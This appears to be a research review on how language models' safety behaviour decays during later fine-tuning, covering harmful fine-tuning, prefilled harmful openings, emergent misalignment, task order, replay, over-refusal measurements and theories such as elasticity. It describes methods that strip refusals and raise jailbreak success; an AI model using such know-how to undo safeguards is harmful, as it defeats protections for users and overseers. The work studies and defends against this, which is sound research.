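| Llama-3.1-8B, science | LoRA | 26.0 points | 3.62% |
| | SafeLoRA, safest | 19.7 points | 3.29% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 21.9 points | 6.72% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | LoRA | 54.0 points | 5.71% |
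| | SafeLoRA, safest | 44.1 points | 6.57% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 52.2 points | 9.74% |

In mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had hardly learned the task, so comparing it with ordinary LoRA would be unfair. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint gained almost as much accuracy as LoRA and gave less than half as many harmful answers, which is much better evidence that SafeLoRA helps. In science, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoints were less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA. SafeLoRA's benefit therefore depended on the model and the task.

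These comparisons use each method's best checkpoint, as selected by the researchers, so the gains are not strictly equal. On the Llama science task, for example, the most accurate checkpoints differ by about four points. A stricter comparison would plot harmfulness against accuracy for each method and compare the methods at the same accuracy. Selection also favours lucky scores. Each method had 20 checkpoints per task (five epochs for each of four LoRA settings), and the one with the lowest measured harmfulness is probably less safe than its score suggests.

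Gain is a poor measure of time once a model has mastered its task. On the simpler tasks, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while harmfulness could still change. A model can also reach the same accuracy several times during training and be more harmful at some of those points than at others. In these cases, researchers also need to report the number of steps or specify a stopping rule, such as choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy. General instruction data such as Alpaca has no standard accuracy test, although a broad measure such as MT-Bench can partly replace one.

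Success on a narrow task can also make the safety score unreliable. After Qwen3-4B learned to answer science questions with a single letter, it often answered unsafe requests the same way. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.01% before fine-tuning to 48.74% after. The researchers recommend always measuring perplexity to identify checkpoints whose answers no longer make sense. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability.

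## How refusals decline under later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals within a few steps. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three datasets and tested it during training with 330 harmful instructions. One dataset had 100 harmful examples. The other two were harmless: SQL Create Context, for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and Samsum, for summarising conversations.

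| Later training | Attack success rate at the start | Partway | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 22.4% after 2 steps, 76.4% after 4 | 87.9% after 6 steps |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 13.6% after 10 steps | 14.9% after more than 600 steps |
| Samsum | 1.5% | 22.1% after 10 steps | 25.5% after more than 600 steps |

On the harmless datasets, 86–90% of the rise came in the first ten steps, which were less than 2% of the training. The remaining rise may be noise, since each of the last two scores has a standard error of about two points. Stopping after one of the three passes through the data would probably have prevented almost none of the rise, but someone who tested only at the end might assume the loss was gradual and recommend shorter training.

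Other aligned behaviour can fail much later in fine-tuning. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow, flawed task makes a model harmful in unrelated ways. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it typically develops after the model has done 75–100% of its learning on the task, so stopping slightly early could avoid nearly all of it. The researchers also tried to create checkpoints for GPT-4o by uploading the training data in pieces, but small pieces produced no measurable change and large ones skipped over the transition.

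### Why the opening words matter

Qi and colleagues explain the early loss by what they call shallow safety alignment: safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. A model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is therefore

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the first token of the answer. Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The model is then as likely as ever to continue a harmful answer once it has begun one.

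The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the harmful instructions researchers tested. When they started its answers with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and starting with a longer apology lowered it to 2.1%. The chat version normally refuses, but it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

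Ordinary safety training does little to correct this. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces harmful openings for training to penalise.

The mechanism may also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. A chat model assigns a high probability to helpful answers that open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in Samsum and similar datasets omit such phrases. The first few tokens therefore produce the largest errors and the largest adjustments to the model's weights. Qi and colleagues suggest that these adjustments also disturb refusals, which begin at the same positions. They observed the large adjustments, but the link to refusals remains a hypothesis.

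*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) directly measured how likely five models were to open with a refusal. Before harmful fine-tuning, the probabilities ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. Afterwards, all five were between 0.03 and 0.07. One model's probability fell by at least 0.85 and another's by less than 0.5, a difference that the nearly identical final scores don't show.

A model that stops refusing a harmful request may still answer it safely. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* used two judges on the same Alpaca checkpoints, one for compliance and one for harm. Compliance was generally higher than harm because some of the models' answers were safe but were not refusals. The refusal rate can therefore fall further than the rate of safe answers in the same run.

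### Did the remedies raise the start or slow the decline?

Qi and colleagues tested two remedies. The first changes only the later training. It limits how far the first five tokens of an answer can shift, by multiplying the usual adjustment for the token at position t by

w = 2σ(β · Δ), where Δ = ln P₀(token) − ln P(token)

P₀ is the original model's probability for the training token, P is the current model's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The strictness β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times as probable as it was originally. With β = 2, the weight w has dropped to 2%, so training has almost stopped raising that token's probability. With β = 0.1, w is still 89%.

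This remedy can't have raised the start, because the model had the same weights as in ordinary fine-tuning. Any advantage at the end comes from better retention. But at the first step w is 1, as in ordinary training, so the researchers added a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. They then tested the two parts separately, always starting from an attack success rate of 1.5%:

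| Later training | Ordinary | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

On Samsum, the warm-up accounted for almost all of the benefit without making the summaries worse. This fits the trajectory, since most of the rise in attack success came in the first ten steps, which a warm-up weakens. The warm-up did nothing against the harmful examples, where the constraint was essential. But the constraint also lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, which was 37.4% with the full remedy, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

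The second remedy changes the safety training. The researchers trained the chat model on answers to 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness.

On direct requests, the attack success rate was 0% for both the original and the retrained model, so this test could not have detected whether the retrained model started out more resistant. A harder test, which supplied five harmful tokens, showed that it did, with rates of 42.1% for the original and 2.8% for the retrained model. After ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum, the rates on direct requests were 23.4% for the original and 2.1% for the retrained model. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, they were 88.9% and 55.2%.

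The second remedy therefore made the model safer at the start, but it is unclear whether it also slowed the decline. The retrained model might have lost just as much safety and still scored better because it started with more. Repeating the harder test after fine-tuning would help settle this. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same number of extra safety examples with ordinary refusals, so some of the benefit may come from additional safety training of any kind.

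Several defences built into models before release look much weaker when the models are tracked throughout later fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) followed defended models through malicious fine-tuning and scored their harmfulness from 0 to 1. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first pass through the data, over the same range of tokens as in the undefended model. At the highest learning rate, six defended versions of Llama-3.1 ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

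Measuring harmfulness only at the end of fine-tuning can also make a defence look too good. With the defence VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while the model's score for general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. The later fall in harmfulness may be due to damage to the model.

### Training objectives that diverge late

The same data can have different effects depending on the objective, the quantity that training minimises. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six objectives for 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, and measured the attack success rate under five kinds of jailbreak.

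Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation with training on such pairs. KL regularisation penalises departures from the original model's output probabilities. Inoculation prompting adds requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. Conditional fine-tuning adds a tag such as "safe" or "unsafe" to each prompt.

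All six objectives left the model about equally vulnerable at 25,000–50,000 tokens, but their effects diverged at 200,000–400,000. Vulnerability rose fastest with supervised fine-tuning and DPO and was lowest with ORPO. A researcher who stopped at 50,000 tokens would conclude that the objective makes no difference to safety, and testing only at 400,000 wouldn't show that the difference appeared so late. Unequal starting points can't explain the divergence, because all six runs began from the same model.

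This late divergence is compatible with the early losses that Qi and colleagues found. Their first ten steps used 640 examples. If each example had 100 tokens, those steps used 64,000 tokens, more than the amount at which the six objectives still looked alike.

The ranking of the objectives is less certain. On mathematics problems, the attack success rate, averaged over all jailbreaks and amounts of training, was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% for KL regularisation. Supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest average of the six objectives, which is hard to reconcile with its rate starting at a similar level to the others and rising most steeply. On the other three datasets, all objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with wide margins of error.

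ORPO may have added safety as well as preserved it. Its pairs contrasted safe with unsafe answers, so the later training included new safety training. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that vulnerability sometimes fell as ORPO training continued, as one would expect if it was adding safety. DPO also used unsafe answers but did not have this benefit, so the safety data can't fully explain ORPO's advantage. ORPO also learned less mathematics. At 800,000 tokens, it reached 60.0% accuracy with an attack success rate of 8.7%, compared with 73.5% and 9.3% for inoculation prompting.

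Under supervised fine-tuning, the model's answers to personality questions changed later still. Its agreement with narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative statements rose clearly only at 400,000–800,000 tokens. ORPO and KL regularisation produced no measurable change in these answers.

### Three tasks in six orders

Developers often fine-tune a model on one task after another. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) did this with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using LoRA and three harmless tasks of 5,000 examples each: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They trained the models on the tasks in all six orders and measured the attack success rate on 240 HarmBench prompts after each task. The rate started at 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.

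| Order of tasks | Llama after each task | Mistral after each task |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4%, 30.4%, 43.3% | 59.2%, 72.5%, 76.2% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4%, 34.6%, 33.8% | 59.2%, 75.0%, 73.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7%, 30.4%, 52.1% | 68.3%, 66.2%, 74.6% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7%, 38.8%, 24.6% | 68.3%, 75.8%, 67.1% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4%, 22.1%, 27.9% | 65.4%, 62.5%, 62.5% |
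| Science, summaries, code | 10.4%, 22.1%, 19.6% | 65.4%, 72.9%, 57.9% |

Every sequence made the model less safe, but the same 15,000 examples left Llama with a final score anywhere from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on their order. Chance is unlikely to explain this range, because repeating the first order in the table with three seeds gave final scores with a standard deviation of only 2.5 points for Llama and 1.3 for Mistral.

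Scores did not always rise from one task to the next. In the last row, Mistral's score was 20.8 points above its start after the second-to-last task but only 5.8 points above it after the final task. The final score alone would suggest mild damage.

A task's effect varies with its place in the training sequence. Code training raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to 30.4% when it came first, but lowered it from 38.8% to 24.6% when it came last, after science. All six of Llama's scores immediately after code were between 19.6% and 30.4%, although the scores just before ranged from 5.8% to 38.8%. A final score may therefore reflect the last task as much as the damage accumulated over the sequence.

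On average, the rate of harmful answers rose by 27.7 percentage points for Llama and 16.6 for Mistral. However, Mistral had the larger proportional fall in the share of prompts without a harmful answer, at 35% compared with 29% for Llama. Neither model had an untreated control, so these figures describe changes in behaviour and can't be converted into retained fractions.

### Replay and output matching

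Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then compared two ways of protecting the models. Both use the same 500 stored examples, mixed into the training for each task. Of these, 350 pair a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 pair a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. Training minimises

L = L_task + β · L_replay + α · L_match

L_replay is small if the model predicts the stored answers well. L_match is small if the model's scores for every possible next token stay close to the original model's on the same text. Setting β = 1 and α = 0 gives replay alone, and setting β = 0 and α = 1 gives output matching alone. The researchers also tried both and neither, and this factorial design can show whether one method changes the effect of the other.

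The table gives final averages over three of the task orders. Over-refusal is the share of 500 difficult but harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused.

| Added to the task training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Nothing | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
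| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The original Mistral answered more than half of the harmful prompts, so it had no low attack success rate to preserve. Replay lowered attack success by 51.1 points from the starting model and raised over-refusal by 53.4 points, so it added a new effect. Output matching lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1, so it mostly preserved the old behaviour, including its faults. Comparing only the final attack success rates would make replay seem far better at preserving safety.

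If a Mistral model without safety training would have answered 80% of the prompts harmfully throughout, the initial effect of safety training would be 27.9 percentage points. With output matching, 33.3 points would remain, a retained fraction of 119%. With replay, 79.0 points would remain, or 283%. A fraction that far above 100% suggests that the later training includes its own safety intervention.

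On Llama, the distinction is easy to miss because the original rate was already so low that both methods end near zero. It is clearer on XSTest's harmless prompts, where the original model refused 4.8%, the model with output matching 4.5%, and the model with replay 24.9%.

The two methods also interfere with each other. On Mistral, output matching lowered attack success from 69.6% to 46.7% without replay but raised it from 1.0% to 7.1% with replay. Because the effect changes direction, rescaling attack success would not remove the interaction. The reversal makes sense if output matching pulls the model towards its original behaviour, which was safer than the result of ordinary fine-tuning but much less safe than the result of replay.

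The researchers also applied SafeLoRA, the method that projects weight updates, to the models trained without protection. On Llama, it lowered attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. They describe this as a trade-off, but it could also be read as a partial return to the original model, since SafeLoRA reversed slightly more than half of each change that fine-tuning had caused. On Mistral, the same setting left attack success at 72.4%, slightly higher than without SafeLoRA.

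An internal measurement could not replace these tests. The researchers tracked the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, its similarity to the original direction was 0.74 after unprotected training and 0.72 after replay, where 1 means no change. Yet the unprotected model answered 69.6% of the harmful prompts and the model trained with replay answered 1.0%. The researchers measured over-refusal only before the first task and after the last, so it is unclear when replay increased it.

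*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that refusals and values can persist differently in the same models. The researchers built desired values into some models from the start of pre-training, then trained all their models on 60,000 chemistry samples. Jailbreak success rose from about 2% to 20–60%, and the early values training gave no clear protection. All the models also did worse on tests of values, but those with the early training still scored higher than the others. Replaying 3,000 safety samples brought jailbreak success back to about 2%. Because this was also the starting rate, we can't tell from this result whether replay preserved the old refusals or taught new ones. Giving the same replay to a model without earlier safety training would help distinguish the two possibilities.

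### Varying the first stage of training

The experiments so far have mostly varied the later training. In an early study of task order, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) also varied the first stage. They used the base version of Llama-2-7B and measured bias and toxicity, because refusals would have complicated the scoring. They trained the model for 100 steps on a safety task and 100 on a general question-answering task, in either order.

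The table shows accuracy on the safety task when that task came first. ToxiGenQA tests whether a model can recognize toxic statements, BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and SaFeRDialogues tests for inoffensive replies to criticism.

| Safety task | After the safety training | Then science questions | Then commonsense questions | Then yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | 91.2% | 84.3% | 87.2% | 53.1% |
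| BBQ | 98.0% | 54.6% | 51.2% | 84.5% |
| SaFeRDialogues | 97.5% | 94.3% | 96.6% | 93.1% |

In all nine pairs, accuracy fell more on the safety task when it was trained first than on the general task when the order was reversed. This doesn't establish that safety training is inherently fragile, because the base model may already have known much of the science, in which case less of its science score depended on the first stage. Answer format also seems to matter. Accuracy on BBQ fell most after training on other questions with lettered choices, and accuracy on ToxiGenQA, which has two possible answers, fell most after training on yes-or-no questions.

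Some losses were also larger than the averages showed. After fine-tuning on the yes-or-no questions, accuracy on ToxiGenQA fell by 38 points overall but by about 48 on statements about Muslims.

Ung and colleagues varied the learning rate of each stage separately. Forgetting increased with a higher rate in the second stage. A higher rate in the first stage reduced forgetting on BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased it on ToxiGenQA. At the lowest first-stage rate, the model had reached only 73.4% on ToxiGenQA, compared with 88–91% at the higher rates, so its score had less room to fall.

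BBQ is more informative about retention. Its starting accuracy was between 97.9% and 98.3% at the four higher first-stage rates, so any differences in forgetting among those runs can't come from visibly different starting scores. How a model reaches a score can apparently affect how long the score lasts, though accuracy so close to 100% may hide differences in how well the model had learned. Ung and colleagues link the forgetting to how sharply the model's error rises around its learned weights.

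A third stage with only 5% of the safety data, or with all the data but only five steps, also restored most of the lost accuracy. The first stage may have had a lasting effect that made relearning quick. Establishing this would require measuring how much a model without the first stage learns from the same brief training.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) offers more recent evidence that the first stage affects retention. Harmful fine-tuning lowered one model's score on a set of alignment questions by 0.46, but lowered the score by only 0.07 for a model that had first received reinforcement learning for beneficial traits. The comparison model had not received an equal amount of other reinforcement learning, so the better retention might come mainly from the amount of that training rather than the traits it targeted.

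## Whether a stronger start means a faster decline

The advice to strengthen a weak intervention and protect a fragile one assumes that developers can change the initial effect without changing the retained fraction. That assumption is wrong if models lose a strong safety behaviour faster because it is strong. Three theories of fine-tuning are relevant to whether this happens, and they predict different shapes for the decline.

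### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return an aligned model to the behaviour it had after pre-training. They treat a model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives a passage probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a passage with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text.

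The theorem concerns a model trained on a huge pre-training dataset (D₁), a much smaller alignment dataset (D₂) and a still smaller dataset for later training (D₃). Each dataset counts in proportion to its size. As D₃ grows, the model compresses D₁ and D₂ less well, but its compression of D₂ worsens about k times as fast, where k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. If pre-training used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, compression of the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast, up to a constant factor.

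Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiff spring hardly stretches and the soft one stretches much more. Pre-training is like the stiff spring because it uses more data.

The theorem explains why alignment might fade faster than general knowledge of language. It doesn't show that strong alignment fades faster than weak alignment. It measures later training as a multiple of the alignment data, and the formula in the proof puts the loss per unit of that measure at roughly C/k, where C is a constant. Each unit contains |D₂| examples, so the loss per example is

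C / (k × |D₂|) = C / |D₁|

The amount of alignment data cancels out, so a model with ten times as much safety training should lose compression at about the same rate per later example. A model with more pre-training should lose it more slowly. The theorem also treats all the data as one mixture, so the order of training doesn't affect the result.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives a more intuitive reason for a link. Deeper alignment moves the model further from its pre-trained state, which creates a stronger restoring force. But if the speed of return is proportional to the distance, the effect decays exponentially, with the same half-life from any starting point. The stronger intervention would lose more percentage points in the same time, but it would retain the same fraction of its initial effect as the weaker one.

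### Experiments with more alignment data

Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Models that had seen more safe or positive examples started with higher scores, but those scores fell faster when the opposite training began. The decline then slowed and levelled off.

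A faster fall from a higher start is weak evidence, because the stronger model has further to fall and the comparison depends on the scale. But Ji and colleagues also report that the models trained on more positive or safe data ended up with worse scores than the others. That crossover would hold on any scale, and it is hard to explain by elasticity alone, since models returning to the same resting point should converge without crossing. Every model in the experiment was trained on at least 1,000 positive or safe examples, so the experiment had no untreated control to show what the opposite training would have done by itself.

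A separate experiment tested whether alignment is easier to undo than to achieve. The researchers saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backward). The training error was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, it was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, though in the closest comparison the figures were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The answers of less-trained checkpoints might be easier to predict, which would lower the backward error even if the models had no tendency to revert to their earlier behavior.

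The decline also seemed to depend on model size and the amount of pre-training. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same pattern appeared in TinyLlama checkpoints as pre-training increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models also responded more strongly to the positive data, so they may just learn more from each example in either direction. The TinyLlama result is the opposite of what C/|D₁| would suggest, although the theorem is about compression and the experiment measured behaviour.

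### Rebound and driving forces

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives an equation for how safety changes at each training step. Its alignment score is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, averaged over prompts. If the judge labels every answer either safe or harmful, the score for safety is one minus the attack success rate.

The equation is simplest when every answer is a single token and training on one answer directly adjusts only that answer's score. Let p be the probability of a safe answer and η the learning rate. Then, for a small step,

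change in p = η · p(1 − p) · (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ dᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

rebound force = −p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the share of the training data that has answer i, aᵢ is the probability of answer i when the model answers safely, and bᵢ is the probability of answer i when the model answers unsafely.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at 99%. If a model almost always answers safely, that rate will therefore hardly change at first, even under a strong push. The factor disappears if we measure safety in log-odds, which change by η times the sum of the two forces.

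The driving force comes from the training data. It is positive if the training answers resemble the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones, negative if they resemble the unsafe ones more, and close to zero if they resemble neither.

The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers. The sum Σ aᵢ² measures how narrow the safe answers are. It equals 1 if the model always uses the same refusal and 0.1 if it uses ten refusals equally often. The table shows the effect of the rebound force alone on a model with ten equally likely safe answers and ten equally likely unsafe ones, with η set to 1.

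| Safe answers at the start | p(1 − p) | Rebound force | Change after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | −0.02 | −0.48 points |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.96 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.72 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | −0.098 | −0.10 points |

Even with an exact equation, whether a stronger start means a faster decline depends on the scale. It always does in log-odds, but in percentage points the model that starts at 99% declines the slowest.

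Narrowness affects the decline more than the starting level does. If the model at 90% always used the same refusal, its rebound force would be −0.89 instead of −0.08, and it would lose about 8 points instead of 0.72.

Despite its name, the rebound force has a formula that doesn't include the pre-trained model. The force is zero when p Σ aᵢ² equals (1 − p) Σ bᵢ², which happens at p = 50% in the table's example and at about 9% if there is only one refusal. Below that value of p, the force increases safety. Under elasticity, by contrast, the model returns to its pre-trained behaviour, whatever that was.

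For answers of ordinary length, a similar equation applies at each token, weighted by the probability that the model reaches that token, so the opening words have more influence, as in shallow safety alignment. A large table of numbers called the kernel measures how strongly training on one text affects predictions about others. Huang and colleagues assume that the kernel's relative pattern stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Earlier work supports this assumption for short full fine-tuning runs on base models, but the assumption fails for pre-training, and they say it is unclear whether their framework holds at industrial scale. Their final equation covers only training by imitation, not reinforcement learning or DPO.

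### Longer and narrower safety training

Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on base models that had been briefly trained on Alpaca to follow instructions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers to harmful prompts in stage 1, then on unsafe answers in stage 2. Safety quickly returned to its level before stage 1, no matter how long stage 1 had lasted.

Conversely, models that had developed emergent misalignment lost most of it after a few steps on harmless data. Elasticity and the rebound force can both explain this, but a theory in which only safety is fragile wouldn't. The driving force can also explain it, since the stage 2 data pushed directly against stage 1 in each case. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the return was a rebound.

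A second experiment came closer to isolating it. The researchers trained models on the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023, paired with one of four sets of safe answers. From narrowest to most diverse, the sets were a single fixed refusal, ten refusals used at random, answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the same answers rewritten in ten styles, including witty and poetic. Stage 2 used either unsafe answers or Alpaca, which should have a small driving force because it has little to do with safety.

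The more diverse training sets made the models safer in stage 1. In stage 2, models trained on narrower sets lost safety faster when compared at the same safety level, so starting safety doesn't explain the difference. The pattern held with Alpaca as well as with unsafe answers.

This is the best evidence here that developers can change persistence separately from the initial effect. It also suggests that one change can improve both, since diverse answers produced a stronger start and a slower decline. But the four sets differ in more than narrowness, because a fixed refusal is one short sentence and Qwen's answers can explain and redirect. The researchers also ordered the sets by how they had made them and didn't measure how narrow the models' answers were. They trained and tested on the same prompts, so the results might differ for unfamiliar requests.

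### Faster relearning from the same score

In stage 3, Huang and colleagues trained the models on the stage 1 data again. So that every model began with the same behaviour, they tested the stage 2 checkpoints at every step around the point where the score reached its original level. In the safety experiment, the chosen checkpoint had to be within half a percentage point of that level. Models with a longer stage 1 then relearned faster. The same happened in the experiments on emergent misalignment and on positive and negative film reviews.

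The equation suggests a possible explanation. Training can change p, or it can redistribute probability among the safe answers and among the unsafe ones without changing p. Stage 2 may restore the original p but leave part of that redistribution in place. Suppose the stage 3 data consist of one particular refusal. If that refusal makes up 10% of a model's safe answers and none of its unsafe ones, the driving force is 0.1. If it makes up 50% of the safe answers because of earlier training, the driving force is 0.5, even though both models give safe answers equally often.

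The researchers looked for such a trace by measuring how well the matched Gemma checkpoints predicted the stage 1 data. The table shows their results for one of three seeds, converted to the geometric mean probability per token.

| Length of stage 1 | Safe answers | Positive film reviews | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.3% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 128 steps | 31.6% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
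| 256 steps | 33.2% | 5.6% | 12.1% |
| 512 steps | 34.5% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| 1,024 steps | 35.3% | 5.6% | 11.9% |

For safe answers and film reviews, the probability rose with the length of stage 1 in all three seeds, but the misalignment results were noisier. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards pre-training can't by itself explain why models with the same score differ according to their history.

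The jump between the first two rows is harder to interpret, because the original model had no stage 2 training. Stage 2 used related text, such as negative film reviews, and training on it could also make a model better at predicting positive reviews. Comparison with a model that went through only stage 2 would show how much of the jump came from stage 1. The differences among the other rows are better evidence, though models with a longer stage 1 may also have needed more stage 2 training to return to the original score.

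The missing control also affects what "baseline" means. The researchers matched each model to its own original score, but E(t) compares it with an untreated control after the same later training. Unsafe training would probably have pushed that control below the original score, so the intervention may still have had a positive effect when the treated models returned to their original scores. Even if E(t) had been exactly zero, the models could have differed in how fast they would relearn, so a measured effect of zero doesn't mean that nothing remains of the intervention. For the same reason, a few steps of harmful training could bring back emergent misalignment in a model that someone has repaired.

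Huang and colleagues call their experiments "consistency evidence". To measure the forces directly, they would need the kernel and the model's probabilities over all possible safe and unsafe answers, and neither is practical to compute for a large language model. They could only check whether behaviour changed in the predicted direction. The results fit the equation, but another mechanism could also produce them.

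### The fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues derive the t⁴ growth in damage described earlier from the path of the weights. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning error and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move, the weights after training time t have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + terms in t³ and higher

The argument requires safety to be very sensitive to a few directions and nearly insensitive to the rest. The gradient g must have almost no component in the sensitive directions, so the first term does little damage. But Hg must have a substantial component there, of size γ once weighted by sensitivity. The path then drifts into the sensitive directions in proportion to t², much as a ball thrown horizontally falls in proportion to t² although it starts with no downward speed. Damage is half the square of the weighted drift, or

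½ · (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

If the fine-tuning task pushes directly on the sensitive directions, as training on explicitly harmful answers presumably would, the drift is proportional to t and the damage is proportional to t².

Under this law, early checkpoints show little of the later loss. Halfway to a given step, the model has suffered one-sixteenth of the loss it will have at that step, and a quarter of the way there, 1/256. If a model following the law gives 32 percentage points fewer safe answers after 100 steps, it would have lost 2 points by step 50 and about 0.1 by step 25. With 240 test prompts, the standard error of a rate near 60% is about 3 points, so even the result at step 50 would probably look like evidence of persistence. Under the t² version, the loss at step 50 would be 8 points, which is much easier to detect.

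The law has several limitations. It gives a lower limit on the damage, so the real loss could begin sooner. The derivation assumes that the model starts with ideal safety behaviour (though a weaker condition is enough) and that training moves in infinitely small steps. A more serious problem is that the proof subtracts an error term proportional to t³, which can be larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴. Unless the error term has a small coefficient, the proof guarantees nothing about the earliest part of training, where the law is supposed to apply.

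The experiments don't test the exponent either. Springer and colleagues first tested whether safety is sensitive to only a few directions, using 100 safe answers and a compressed version of the sensitivity calculation, and the results supported this. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, which measures how much of the final change in weights lay along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, high overlap generally went with harmful behaviour. An exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety. Fine-tuning on these raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the overlap was much like that of ordinary harmless data.

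With LoRA, overlap was not clearly related to harmfulness. The paper calls damage "structurally inevitable" under its conditions, but Llama's harmfulness stayed at 1.10 after LoRA training on conversation summaries or mathematics problems. Those conditions may not have held, or the damage may have been too small to measure. The researchers scored each model only after training, so their results don't show when any damage occurred.

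### Telling the theories apart

The table shows different ways the same loss could build up. In each row, a model starts with 90% safe answers and has 58% after 100 steps. The rows illustrate possible shapes of decline and are not forecasts from the papers.

| Assumed shape | Loss by step 25 | Loss by step 50 | Loss by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic return, slowing towards a resting point of 40% | 11.3 points | 20.0 points | 32 points |
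| Constant total force in Huang's equation | 5.1 points | 12.1 points | 32 points |
| Fourth-power law | 0.1 points | 2.0 points | 32 points |

The elastic curve is steepest at the start. In Huang's equation, a constant force makes the loss start more slowly, peak in speed when about half of the answers are safe, and slow again as safe answers become rare. The forces actually change during training, so the equation allows many other shapes. The fourth-power curve is almost flat at first and then steepens, but its theory covers only the early phase.

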